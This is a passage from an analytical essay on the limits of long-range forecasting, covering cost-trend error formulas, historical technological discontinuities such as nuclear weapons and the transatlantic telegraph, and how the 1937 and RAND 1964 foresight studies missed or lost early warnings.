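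The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate over the τ years, adding σ²τ to the variance of the error. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds σ²τ²/m. In the simple case, where each year's shock is independent of the last, the total is

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With m = 20 and σ = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules, the variance at five years is 0.0225 × 6.25, so one standard error is 0.375 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5 in cost. At thirty years the variance is 0.0225 × 75, and one standard error is a factor of about 3.7. At either horizon, roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall between the forecast divided by the factor and the forecast multiplied by it.

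The two sources of error contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the record, which is twenty years in this example. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty is about the trend, so the accuracy of a thirty-year forecast from twenty years of data depends mainly on how well the forecaster has measured the trend.

In practice the errors are larger, because shocks tend to carry over into the following year. When Farmer and Lafond assumed that they did not, the predicted squared errors were only about half of those observed. Allowing for correlation between neighbouring years gave a good match. The last column below uses their corrected formula with the same σ and m.

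| Horizon | One standard error, independent shocks | One standard error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 10 years | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 20 years | Factor of 2.6 | Factor of 3.6 |
| 30 years | Factor of 3.7 | Factor of 5.8 |

Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980. Thirty more years at that rate would cut their cost to about a twentieth of its starting level. If shocks are correlated, the range within one standard error of that forecast runs from nearly a third of the starting cost to less than a hundredth. A planner could be fairly confident that modules would get cheaper, but would know little about how much cheaper.

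The thirty-year figures may be too optimistic. They go beyond the twenty years that Farmer and Lafond mainly tested, and at the longer horizons they tested, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies whose full records showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known which technologies would later fail that test. But much of their data was rough, and they think better data would improve the forecasts.

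Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced so far, whereas the approach above relates it to time. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. If they agree about the cost of batteries in 2050, that is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

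General economic statistics also become harder to forecast somewhere beyond 25 years. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series of about 150 years each, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, from up to 18 countries. They forecast averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, with ranges meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time. Simple models came reasonably close to that rate at 10 and 25 years, but none did at 50.

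The failure at 50 years is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. For growth in income per person, the first fifty-year test period was 1919–1968 and the last was 1971–2020, so each country had only about two periods that don't overlap. The success at 25 years is limited too, because a range can contain the outcome as often as it should and still be too wide to guide decisions.

### US energy use in 2000

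In these tests the researchers applied fixed rules to past data. People making real forecasts also have to decide which trend to extend. During the 1960s and 1970s, many forecasters predicted how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared those forecasts with the actual figure of 103 exajoules in *What Can History Teach Us?* (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

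| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| *Resources in America's Future*, 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% |
| Revised version of that forecast, 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% |

The 1963 forecast looked furthest ahead but was the most accurate of the four, so distance was not the main cause of error. It had also been about right for 1980, but only by luck, because energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and more slowly in the 1970s.

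The last forecast before the embargo assumed that energy use would keep growing in step with the economy, as it had for decades. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Americans found ways to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped keeping pace with the economy. The forecast had assumed growth of 3.6% a year, about 2.5 percentage points too high, which is enough to double the answer over 27 years. The τ²/m term of the cost model represents this kind of error. Better price forecasts wouldn't have solved the problem. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones for 2000 and still overestimated energy use by more than 60%.

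Averaging forecasts worked well for Tetlock and colleagues, and helped most at the 25-year horizon, because participants made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. But in a government review of dozens of energy forecasts from the 1970s, almost all were too high, so their average would have been too high as well.

The physicist Amory Lovins was an exception. His "soft path" scenario came very close to the country's total energy use in 2000. But he projected falling energy use at the end of the century, when it was rising. He also expected no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country had, so his scenario would have misled anyone deciding which power stations to build.

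Craig and colleagues conclude that the forecasters systematically underestimated their uncertainty. They add that a forecast can fail because people act on it, as when a warning of shortages leads a government to promote efficiency. Some of these studies did influence policy, so not all of the error is a failure of foresight, but errors of either kind can harm a utility that orders power stations for demand that never comes.

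### What is still predictable after 25 years

A few kinds of question remain somewhat predictable at this distance. Forecasters can say which countries are likely to acquire nuclear weapons, because they can learn from earlier cases and a weapons programme shows signs years ahead. They can give a sensible range for average growth or inflation. They can usually say whether a technology with a long record of falling costs will be cheaper, but not what it will cost.

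In each case, forecasters have a base rate or a trend to start from, but neither is enough by itself. Border changes have a base rate, but forecasters could add very little to it when predicting 25 years ahead. American energy use followed a reliable trend until 1973, and the forecasters who trusted it most did worst.

The cost formula gives much less precise forecasts when the record is shorter. With five yearly changes to learn from instead of twenty, one standard error at thirty years rises from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of about 9, even if shocks are independent and the forecaster already knows how large they are. A first-of-its-kind technology has no record before anyone builds it, so m, the number of yearly changes observed, is zero and the formula cannot be used.

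A forecaster can take a base rate from a wider class of events, but the rate depends on the class chosen. Of the 21 candidates that Tetlock and colleagues listed in 1988, three (14%) became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. Those three are 1.5% of the world's roughly 200 countries. People broadly agree on which countries could plausibly build a bomb, but the right class is less clear for an invention with no precedent. One person might count every technology that scientists have ever proposed, and another might count only those with a working prototype. Either class gives a base rate, but nobody can check which class was right until much later.

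The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Proliferation experts put it at 11% within 25 years and the others at 18%. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had occurred in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the others' 0.73. Twenty-five years without an attack is compatible with both estimates, so it can't show which was closer to the true risk. Forecasts of an unprecedented technology are also hard to judge, because there is only one first arrival to check them against, and by then it is too late to improve the warning.

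## What makes a technological discontinuity hard to see in advance?

A first-of-its-kind technology has no track record to extrapolate. Researchers can still ask how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trends, why, and what a well-informed person could have known beforehand. AI Impacts, a research group, spent several years collecting such cases to learn whether progress in AI is likely to be abrupt. Anyone who followed the right measure could have foreseen some of these jumps years ahead, but others depended on discoveries that nobody had made ten years earlier.

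### Ten large jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports on 37 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structures and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events clearly put a measure more than 100 years ahead of its earlier trend, and five more put a measure ahead by 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least 10 years, but the earlier record was too short or too noisy for this to mean much.

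| Event | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | About 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 1,335 |
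| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

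Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgements. She would not be surprised if corrections changed one or two entries in the list of ten, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

How the researchers chose their cases matters more than errors in the data. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they started from about ninety suggestions, some submitted after they offered a reward, and favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts (2015) found a large, clear jump in 12 of 38 measures (the project's totals vary between 37 and 38) and treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

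On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any one year. Treated as an upper bound, that rate implies a chance of at most about 3% over thirty years (1 − 0.999³⁰, by the formula in the previous section). A planner who follows a hundred such trends for thirty years should therefore expect up to three large jumps, but can't tell from the rate which trends will jump. Grace found jumps more common than she had expected. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, had described jumps of more than about ten years as rare on "natural and desirable metrics".

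### Calculating the size of a jump

The researchers measure a jump by calculating how many years the same progress would have taken on the old trend, then subtracting the years that passed. In their example, a measure that had been rising by 2 a year went from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

Exponential trends need logarithms. If a measure grew from a to b over T years and then jumped to c, the jump equals

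T · ln(c/b) / ln(b/a)

years of earlier progress, again minus the years that passed between b and c.

For explosives, the measure is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit weight of the explosive. It rose from about 0.5 to about 2 in roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons took it to about 4,500 in 1945. On these rounded figures, the 1945 jump equals about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend was exponential (1,000 × ln(2,250)/ln(4)), or about 3 million years if it was linear (1,000 × 4,498/1.5).

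AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the exponential trend and puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years. Most of the difference from 5,600 is due to rounding, since the same formula gives about 6,800 years with 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942 and 1,142 years since the first gunpowder in the data. A modest change in a slow early trend can add more than a thousand years to the result, so the exact figure means little. But whether the figure is 5,600, 7,000 or 3 million years, the bomb was far beyond what the history of explosives could have led people to expect.

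The Great Eastern's jump is much less certain. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. If warship size grew exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the growth seems to have been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a fixed date, which would put the ship only 11 or 13 years ahead.

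When growth is hyperbolic, a ship can be several times larger than the trend predicts and still be only about a decade early. If size is k/(D − t), where t is the year and D is the date at which the curve becomes infinite, then size doubles each time the remaining years halve. If D is 1870, twelve years remain in 1858, and the curve reaches five times its 1858 value in 1867, when 2.4 years remain. A ship five times the trend size in 1858 is therefore about ten years early, and no ship of any size could be more than twelve years early.

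The hyperbola fits the warships better, but it implies infinitely large ships by about 1870. A forecaster who had chosen the best-fitting curve in 1857 would have found the Great Eastern unsurprising but been badly wrong about what followed. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

### Does the answer depend on the measure?

The choice of measure can matter even more than the shape of the curve. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took over a week to carry a message across. For short messages, the telegraph was a jump equal to about two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but the ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

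Nuclear weapons also showed no clear gain on one important measure, explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars and excluding development. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT doesn't include the casing or other parts of a conventional bomb.

In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, one reader argued that with enough archives and hindsight, people can find some measure on which almost any development looks continuous, so we learn very little from calling it continuous. It would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the large groups that had to respond to them. European shipbuilding, for example, progressed steadily, but its effects on the Aztecs were sudden.

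AI Impacts tried to guard against people constructing obscure measures just because they contain a jump. It excluded measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also emphasised the number of events over the number of jumps, because one event can produce jumps in many similar measures.

Sempere replied that he had not chosen measures at all. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He found big jumps in 12 of them, or 24%, and guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the total, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Engineers improved radar, one of the 12, through several versions during the Second World War, but fast enough to make German submarines far less effective. His approach avoids the problem of choosing measures by relying on one person's judgement, and he admits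 that someone with his interests may see too many jumps.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. If so, another way for forecasters to avoid surprises is to follow those measures. The later data fit this idea. Sixteen measures of product features, such as the size of ships, had two large jumps each on average, whereas six measures closer to a product's main purpose had none. The groups are small, and the researchers sorted the measures into them by judgement.

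The bomb shows the limits of this advice. A planner who followed explosive power per dollar would have seen nothing unusual in 1945. But one aircraft could now do what had taken a fleet, and Grace notes that the aircraft and crews cost far more than the bombs they carried. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly while the cost of explosive power did not. A planner who follows a smooth measure avoids surprise only if that measure turns out to be the one that matters, and people often learn which one matters after the technology has arrived.

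### Why nuclear weapons jumped so far

Grace's 2020 report lists four features of nuclear weapons that could explain their jump: a new physical phenomenon, a sudden rise in spending, late understanding, and a threshold. These features affect the chance of foreseeing a jump in different ways.

Nuclear weapons caused a large discontinuity because they used a new source of energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from the nucleus. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy stored in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules and hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. The weakest nuclear source holds more than half a million, with nothing on the list between it and hydrogen, and uranium in a breeder reactor can yield about 80 million. Any weapon that made reasonable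 use of nuclear energy would therefore be far above the old trend. Extrapolating that trend from 1930 might have predicted later chemical explosives quite well, but it contained no evidence that nuclear energy existed.

New technologies often start out barely better than what they replace. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars, for example, were only slightly faster. Nobody built feeble nuclear bombs first, because a nuclear explosion requires a threshold amount of material, called the critical mass. The explosion depends on a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others. In a lump smaller than the critical mass, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out.

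A commenter on Grace's article disputed this explanation, pointing out that engineers can make very weak nuclear weapons, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the power of about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that such a weapon is also small, so its power for its weight is much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. AI Impacts, too, attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes this jump from another that people sometimes confuse with it, in which a pile of nuclear fuel can go quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material.

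Spending mostly explains when the first atomic bomb was built. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. About half of that went to enriching uranium by several methods at once, which was expensive but saved time. Grace argues that if physicists had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent very little on them each year, the first bomb would have come much later but still been enormously powerful.

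In other cases, spending or intention explains nearly the whole jump. The steamship Great Eastern existed mainly because Brunel wanted to build it. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away during the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, roughly two and a half times the previous record in AI Impacts' data. It was inaccurate, fired small shells and wore out its barrel quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody wanted one until the German army decided to frighten the people of Paris. Foreseeing a jump like that requires predicting what somebody will want, and the engineering record is little help with that.

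Late understanding of what is possible reduces warning the most. Progress is often smooth because people build something as soon as it is barely worth the cost, so the first version is barely better than the alternative. Nuclear weapons were an exception. A few years before their first use, even physicists did not generally think them possible, so nobody had considered a bomb and rejected it as too expensive. By the time physicists took the idea seriously, a bomb was already worth a vast sum. Their earlier ignorance prevented people from exploiting nuclear energy in small steps and left nobody in a position to warn of it.

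An accepted theory can make a discontinuity harder to see in advance, as happened with superconductors. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and from 1911 researchers slowly found ones that worked at higher temperatures. Physicists understood a Nobel-winning theory from 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero), so an expert consulted in 1985 would have had good reason to call anything much higher impossible. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that limit. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

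### Thresholds that an observer could have seen coming

Some thresholds make a jump easier to foresee. Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. At the rate ships had been improving, that increase in speed would have taken 351 years.

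Aircraft improved more gradually than the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which liners averaged on record crossings by 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly no more than a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years aircraft became faster and flew further, but the gain in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until they could fly across the ocean, when the whole gain appeared at once.

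An observer who followed only the Atlantic record would have had no warning of the jump, but one who followed aircraft could have roughly estimated its date and size by asking when their range would reach 1,600 miles and how fast they would be flying by then.

The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because physics ties its range to its speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be moving fast enough at the start to coast the rest of the way. On a flat Earth without air, an object launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is gravitational acceleration, and covers the ground at v/√2. For 1,600 miles (about 2,600 kilometres), that is roughly 7,000 knots over the ground, which is also Grace's estimate. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' Atlantic record before the missile, a Lockheed Constellation in 1945, averaged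 288 knots. Any missile launched this way that could cross the ocean was bound to break the record by a huge margin.

An observer could have made the same calculation in the 1940s. The German V-2 rocket reached a height of about 175 kilometres in 1944. In the same simplified physics, an object launched at 45 degrees travels twice as far as it would rise if launched straight up, so such a rocket could travel about 350 kilometres, at a ground speed of about 2,500 knots. Crossing the Atlantic required about seven times that range, which meant less than three times the speed. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and AI Impacts measures the jump at about 500 years of progress at past rates.

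Grace concludes that people could plausibly have predicted this jump by comparing rockets with aircraft. She doesn't show that anyone did, and it is easier to pick the right trend after the event. In 1944 an observer would also have had to judge whether rockets would keep improving or stall, as ships did after the Great Eastern. The calculation gives the size of the jump if a missile ever crosses the ocean, but predicting the date still requires extending a trend, with the errors described in the previous section.

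### From moonshine to fission

Nobody could have foreseen nuclear weapons by extending a trend, because before 1938 there was no progress in nuclear explosives to track. The only possible warning was in physics. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a British scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, most of the particles missed, and the process consumed far more energy than it released.

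The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and thought of a way round the problem. The year before, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge and so isn't repelled by nuclei. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself and double at every step. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

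Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work. In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Early in 1939 several laboratories confirmed that the splitting released more neutrons, so uranium might sustain the reaction Szilard had imagined. According to Grace, physicists generally came to believe that a bomb was plausible around that year. The United States tested one in July 1945.

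Szilard therefore had about twelve years' notice, and most other physicists had six or seven. A government that asked the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain in 1933 would have received an answer that was confident and well reasoned but wrong. Szilard had the right answer, but he was much less prominent, had no material to demonstrate it with, and soon took steps to keep it secret.

### Can anyone predict an invention?

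The philosopher Karl Popper thought this kind of ignorance was unavoidable. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he argued that people cannot predict the course of history because the growth of human knowledge influences it, and they cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how their scientific knowledge will grow. Popper considered the second premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An essay in Mises Wire explains that if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already have it.

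Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can predict a radically new concept, and he illustrates this with a story. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and by doing so he invents the wheel, so it is no longer a future invention that he can predict.

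Popper's middle step is too strong, because people can know that a question will have an answer without knowing the answer. Anyone can predict that mathematicians will calculate more digits of pi next year, though nobody can say what those digits will be. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers widely by 2000 without having to design the machines. Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery, but for most decisions, people only need to know what a technology would do and whether it could exist.

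People can often describe a technology's effects long before anyone has a design for it. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* described atomic bombs that destroyed cities. Wells got the mechanism wrong, since his bombs went on exploding for days, but a reader could still have asked how a country would defend itself against a single bomb that destroyed a city. Similarly, the first speaker in MacIntyre's story could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

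Feasibility is harder to foresee, and the difficulty varies by case. The laws of motion showed that a fast enough rocket could cross an ocean, whatever its engine looked like. In 1933 Szilard could say that a chain reaction was possible if a suitable element existed, but knowing whether one did required a discovery. For superconductors, the best available theory gave the wrong answer until the year before the jump. An observer who asks only about feasibility can therefore avoid Popper's objection when existing knowledge settles the question, but not when the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has done.

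MacIntyre's version of the argument still holds for technologies whose effects nobody has yet imagined. A forecaster can't list such a technology, even as an unlikely possibility. At most, a forecaster can estimate how often such technologies appear, as Grace estimated the rate of jumps, and expect some surprises without being able to describe them.

### How much warning did people have?

How much warning people had of a technology depends on what counts as credible warning. It could date from the first proposal that identified a mechanism that later worked or, by a stricter standard, from the later result that first removed the main doubt about whether the technology was possible. The table shows both dates for five technologies.

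| Technology and arrival | First sound proposal | First result that removed the main doubt | Warning from proposal | Warning from result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | 1809: Cayley's theory of a fixed wing with separate propulsion | 1896: Langley's steam-powered model flies about a kilometre | 94 years | 7 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 1933: Szilard's chain reaction | 1938: Hahn and Strassmann split uranium | 12 years | 7 years |
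| Spaceflight, 1957 | 1903: Tsiolkovsky's calculations for a liquid-fuelled rocket | 1942: a V-2 reaches 85 kilometres | 54 years | 15 years |
| Internet, 1983 | 1964: Baran's design for a network that splits messages into blocks | 1969: the ARPANET links its first computers | 19 years | 14 years |
| Superconductors above 90 kelvin, 1987 | None | 1986: the first ceramic superconductor of the family | None | 1 year |

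The English engineer George Cayley had the right principle for flight, which was to use a wing to lift the aircraft and a separate engine to drive it, but no engine of his time was light enough. Samuel Langley's unpiloted model later showed that an engine could keep a heavier-than-air machine flying. H. G. Wells's novel offered no mechanism that anyone could check, so it doesn't count as advance notice of nuclear weapons.

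The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how fast a rocket must go to leave the Earth and which fuels might be powerful enough. The V-2 showed that engineers could build a large rocket of that kind. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite fifteen years later.

Paul Baran of RAND designed his network to keep working after a nuclear attack. The ARPANET, a US military research network, showed that computers at distant sites could exchange data over a network of this kind. The internet's arrival is dated here to 1983, when the ARPANET adopted the common rules that still let separate networks join together. By contrast, no earlier proposal identified the ceramics that later worked as superconductors, so their discovery was the first sign of them.

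The stricter date, when a result removed the main doubt, is usually more useful to a planner. In the early nineteenth century, Cayley's theory was one of many ideas about flying machines, and a government could not have prepared for all of them. Counting from the stricter date, the warning was between one and fifteen years, so a study written thirty years before any of the five technologies arrived would have been too early to include that result. Sound proposals were available by then for flight and spaceflight, but not for the other three.

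These are five well-known successes, and a random sample of technologies might look different. The arrival dates are also open to dispute. If the internet arrived only when large numbers of people went online in the mid-1990s, the ARPANET gave about 25 years' warning. If the airplane arrived only with transatlantic flight, Langley's model gave 23. When a technology spreads slowly, its first working version gives further warning. Nuclear weapons gave almost no such warning, because the United States used one in war three weeks after the first test.

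A technology can have a long history and still give people very little warning of a big jump. For 11 technologies, Sempere counted the years from the technology's beginnings, or from 1750 if it began earlier, to its first big jump. The average was 88 years, and only three of the waits were shorter than 40. But he counted radar from 1887, when physicists began to study related phenomena, and none of them could have known what radar would do to submarines in the 1940s.

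A jump can also be a sign of further change. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year, then began to rise by almost 6. Observers who had not predicted the discovery of 1986 could still expect rapid progress afterwards if they revised their forecasts within months.

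## Why do foresight exercises miss the discontinuities they look for?

There was some warning before several of the jumps in the previous section, but it was in an obscure paper, a secret patent or a calculation that few people made. The organisers of a foresight exercise hope to find such warnings and pass them on to someone who can act. Two American studies, from 1937 and 1964, show how often organisers miss such warnings and how they can lose one after finding it.

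### The thirteen inventions of 1937

In July 1937 the US government's National Resources Committee published *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions*, a 450,000-word study of coming inventions. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the sociologist William Ogburn directed the work and President Roosevelt took the report on a weekend cruise.

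The committee picked 13 inventions that "may soon be widely used with resultant social influences or significance" and urged the government to study their effects at once. The list, as printed in Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937), included television, plastics, air conditioning, the mechanical cotton picker, prefabricated houses, helicopters, petrol made from coal, and crops grown in tanks of nutrient solution. Most of these spread, though petrol from coal and tank-grown crops stayed marginal in the United States. A judge using the rules described earlier would probably still give the committee a high score.

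The committee's list included car trailers but left out nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers, all of which were in use within ten years. The full text is long and might mention any of these elsewhere, but the list shows which technologies the committee advised readers to study first.

The committee could have avoided some of these omissions. Allen (1952), in *The Big Change*, recalls that Alexander Fleming first described penicillin in 1929, so anyone who read the medical journals could have found it, though years passed before anyone realised what it could do. British researchers under Robert Watson-Watt were already developing radar in 1937, but in secret. Physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fission, so the committee could not have known about it. Allen thinks the Manhattan Project later did in under five years what might otherwise have taken a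 generation.

The committee also chose only inventions that already existed in some form in 1937, such as petrol made from coal, which European companies were selling. So Ogburn's team was forecasting how far existing inventions would spread, which is useful but much easier than forecasting new ones.

### RAND's forecasts for 1984 and 2000

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried to look further ahead. They approached about 150 experts for RAND's first large Delphi survey, and 82 replied, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and a typical round drew 14 or 15 replies per panel.

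Gordon and Helmer told the science panel that a study which starts from current technology tends to leave out discontinuities. They reasoned that experts might foresee breakthroughs by thinking about what the world needed, so they asked for inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Requiring feasibility worked against their purpose, because an expert who wrongly believes something to be impossible, as Rutherford did about atomic power in 1933, will leave it off the list.

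The table gives some of the resulting forecasts. The middle half is the range left after removing the earliest quarter and the latest quarter of the answers.

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In service in 1969 |
| Simple and effective birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Widely available by 1970 |
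| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | None by 2000 |
| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | None by 2000 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | None by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | None by 2000 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First approved human trial in 1990 |

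*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), RAND's own informal look back, adds artificial organs and automatic translation to the successes. The space forecasts were less accurate. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon, and their summary of 2000 included a human landing on Mars. They also forecast a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, which was about a billion too low.

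These panels made bold forecasts, and most of their errors were predictions of things that didn't happen. But we can learn more about discontinuities from what they left out. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, writes that the forecasters of the 1960s did not anticipate miniaturisation, or computing so cheap that people would own their own machines. But the first round of RAND's science panel produced 49 possible breakthroughs, including electronics miniaturised to the molecular level and computing machines becoming the most important source of intelligence on Earth. The published chart of 31 breakthroughs omits both, though it includes telepathy and long comas as a form of time travel.

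The organisers made much of this selection themselves. After the second questionnaire, they judged that the panel roughly agreed on 10 of the 49 items. They kept 17 of the other 39 for further questions and dropped 22. They don't explain each choice, so we can't tell whether miniaturisation seemed too doubtful, too obvious or too dull. They later concluded that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, which might have saved some of the items they rejected early.

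### How a Delphi survey loses its early answers

Even when an item survives, the organisers can lose the warning when they summarise the experts' answers. Gordon and Helmer asked each expert to spread probability over a series of periods, then reduced each answer to the year by which the expert thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. If an expert gave a technology a 30% chance of arriving within ten years but didn't reach 50% until year 35, the organisers would record only "35 years" and discard the 30% before combining the experts' answers.

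Combining experts' answers can also hide early forecasts. Imagine a panel of twenty experts on a new technology. Three expect it in 8 years, four in 25, six in 30, four in 40 and three in 60. The median is 30 years and the middle half runs from 25 to 40. This published range would be the same if the three who answered 8 years had answered 24. Five or six of the twenty would have to give an early date for the range to include it.

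Now suppose the organisers ask each expert for the probability of arrival within ten years and average the answers. If the three say 100% and the other seventeen say zero, the average is 3/20, or 15%. If the three say 70% and the others say 2%, it is (3 × 0.70 + 17 × 0.02)/20, or about 12%. A government might well prepare for a 12% chance of a transformative technology within ten years, but it would probably do nothing about one that seemed at least 25 years away.

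The drawback of averaging is that it also preserves the opinions of cranks. Three telepathy enthusiasts would produce the same 12%. The organisers would still have to investigate why the three disagreed, but they would at least know about the disagreement.

The loss is worse at long horizons. In the RAND survey, the range covering the middle half of answers was on average about as wide as the distance to the median date, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median was 30 years away, the range typically ran from about 20 to 50 years away. A reader who saw only the range would not learn that anyone expected the technology within the next decade.

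Repeating the questions then narrows the range. Across the repeated questions in four of the panels, the middle half of answers typically ended up about five-eighths as wide as it began. For the IQ-test machine, it ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third questionnaire and from 1984 to 2000 in the fourth, after Gordon and Helmer had clarified the question. No such machine appeared between 1984 and 2000, so the panel had narrowed its range by dropping later dates that were closer to the truth. The same process can just as easily remove early dates that are right.

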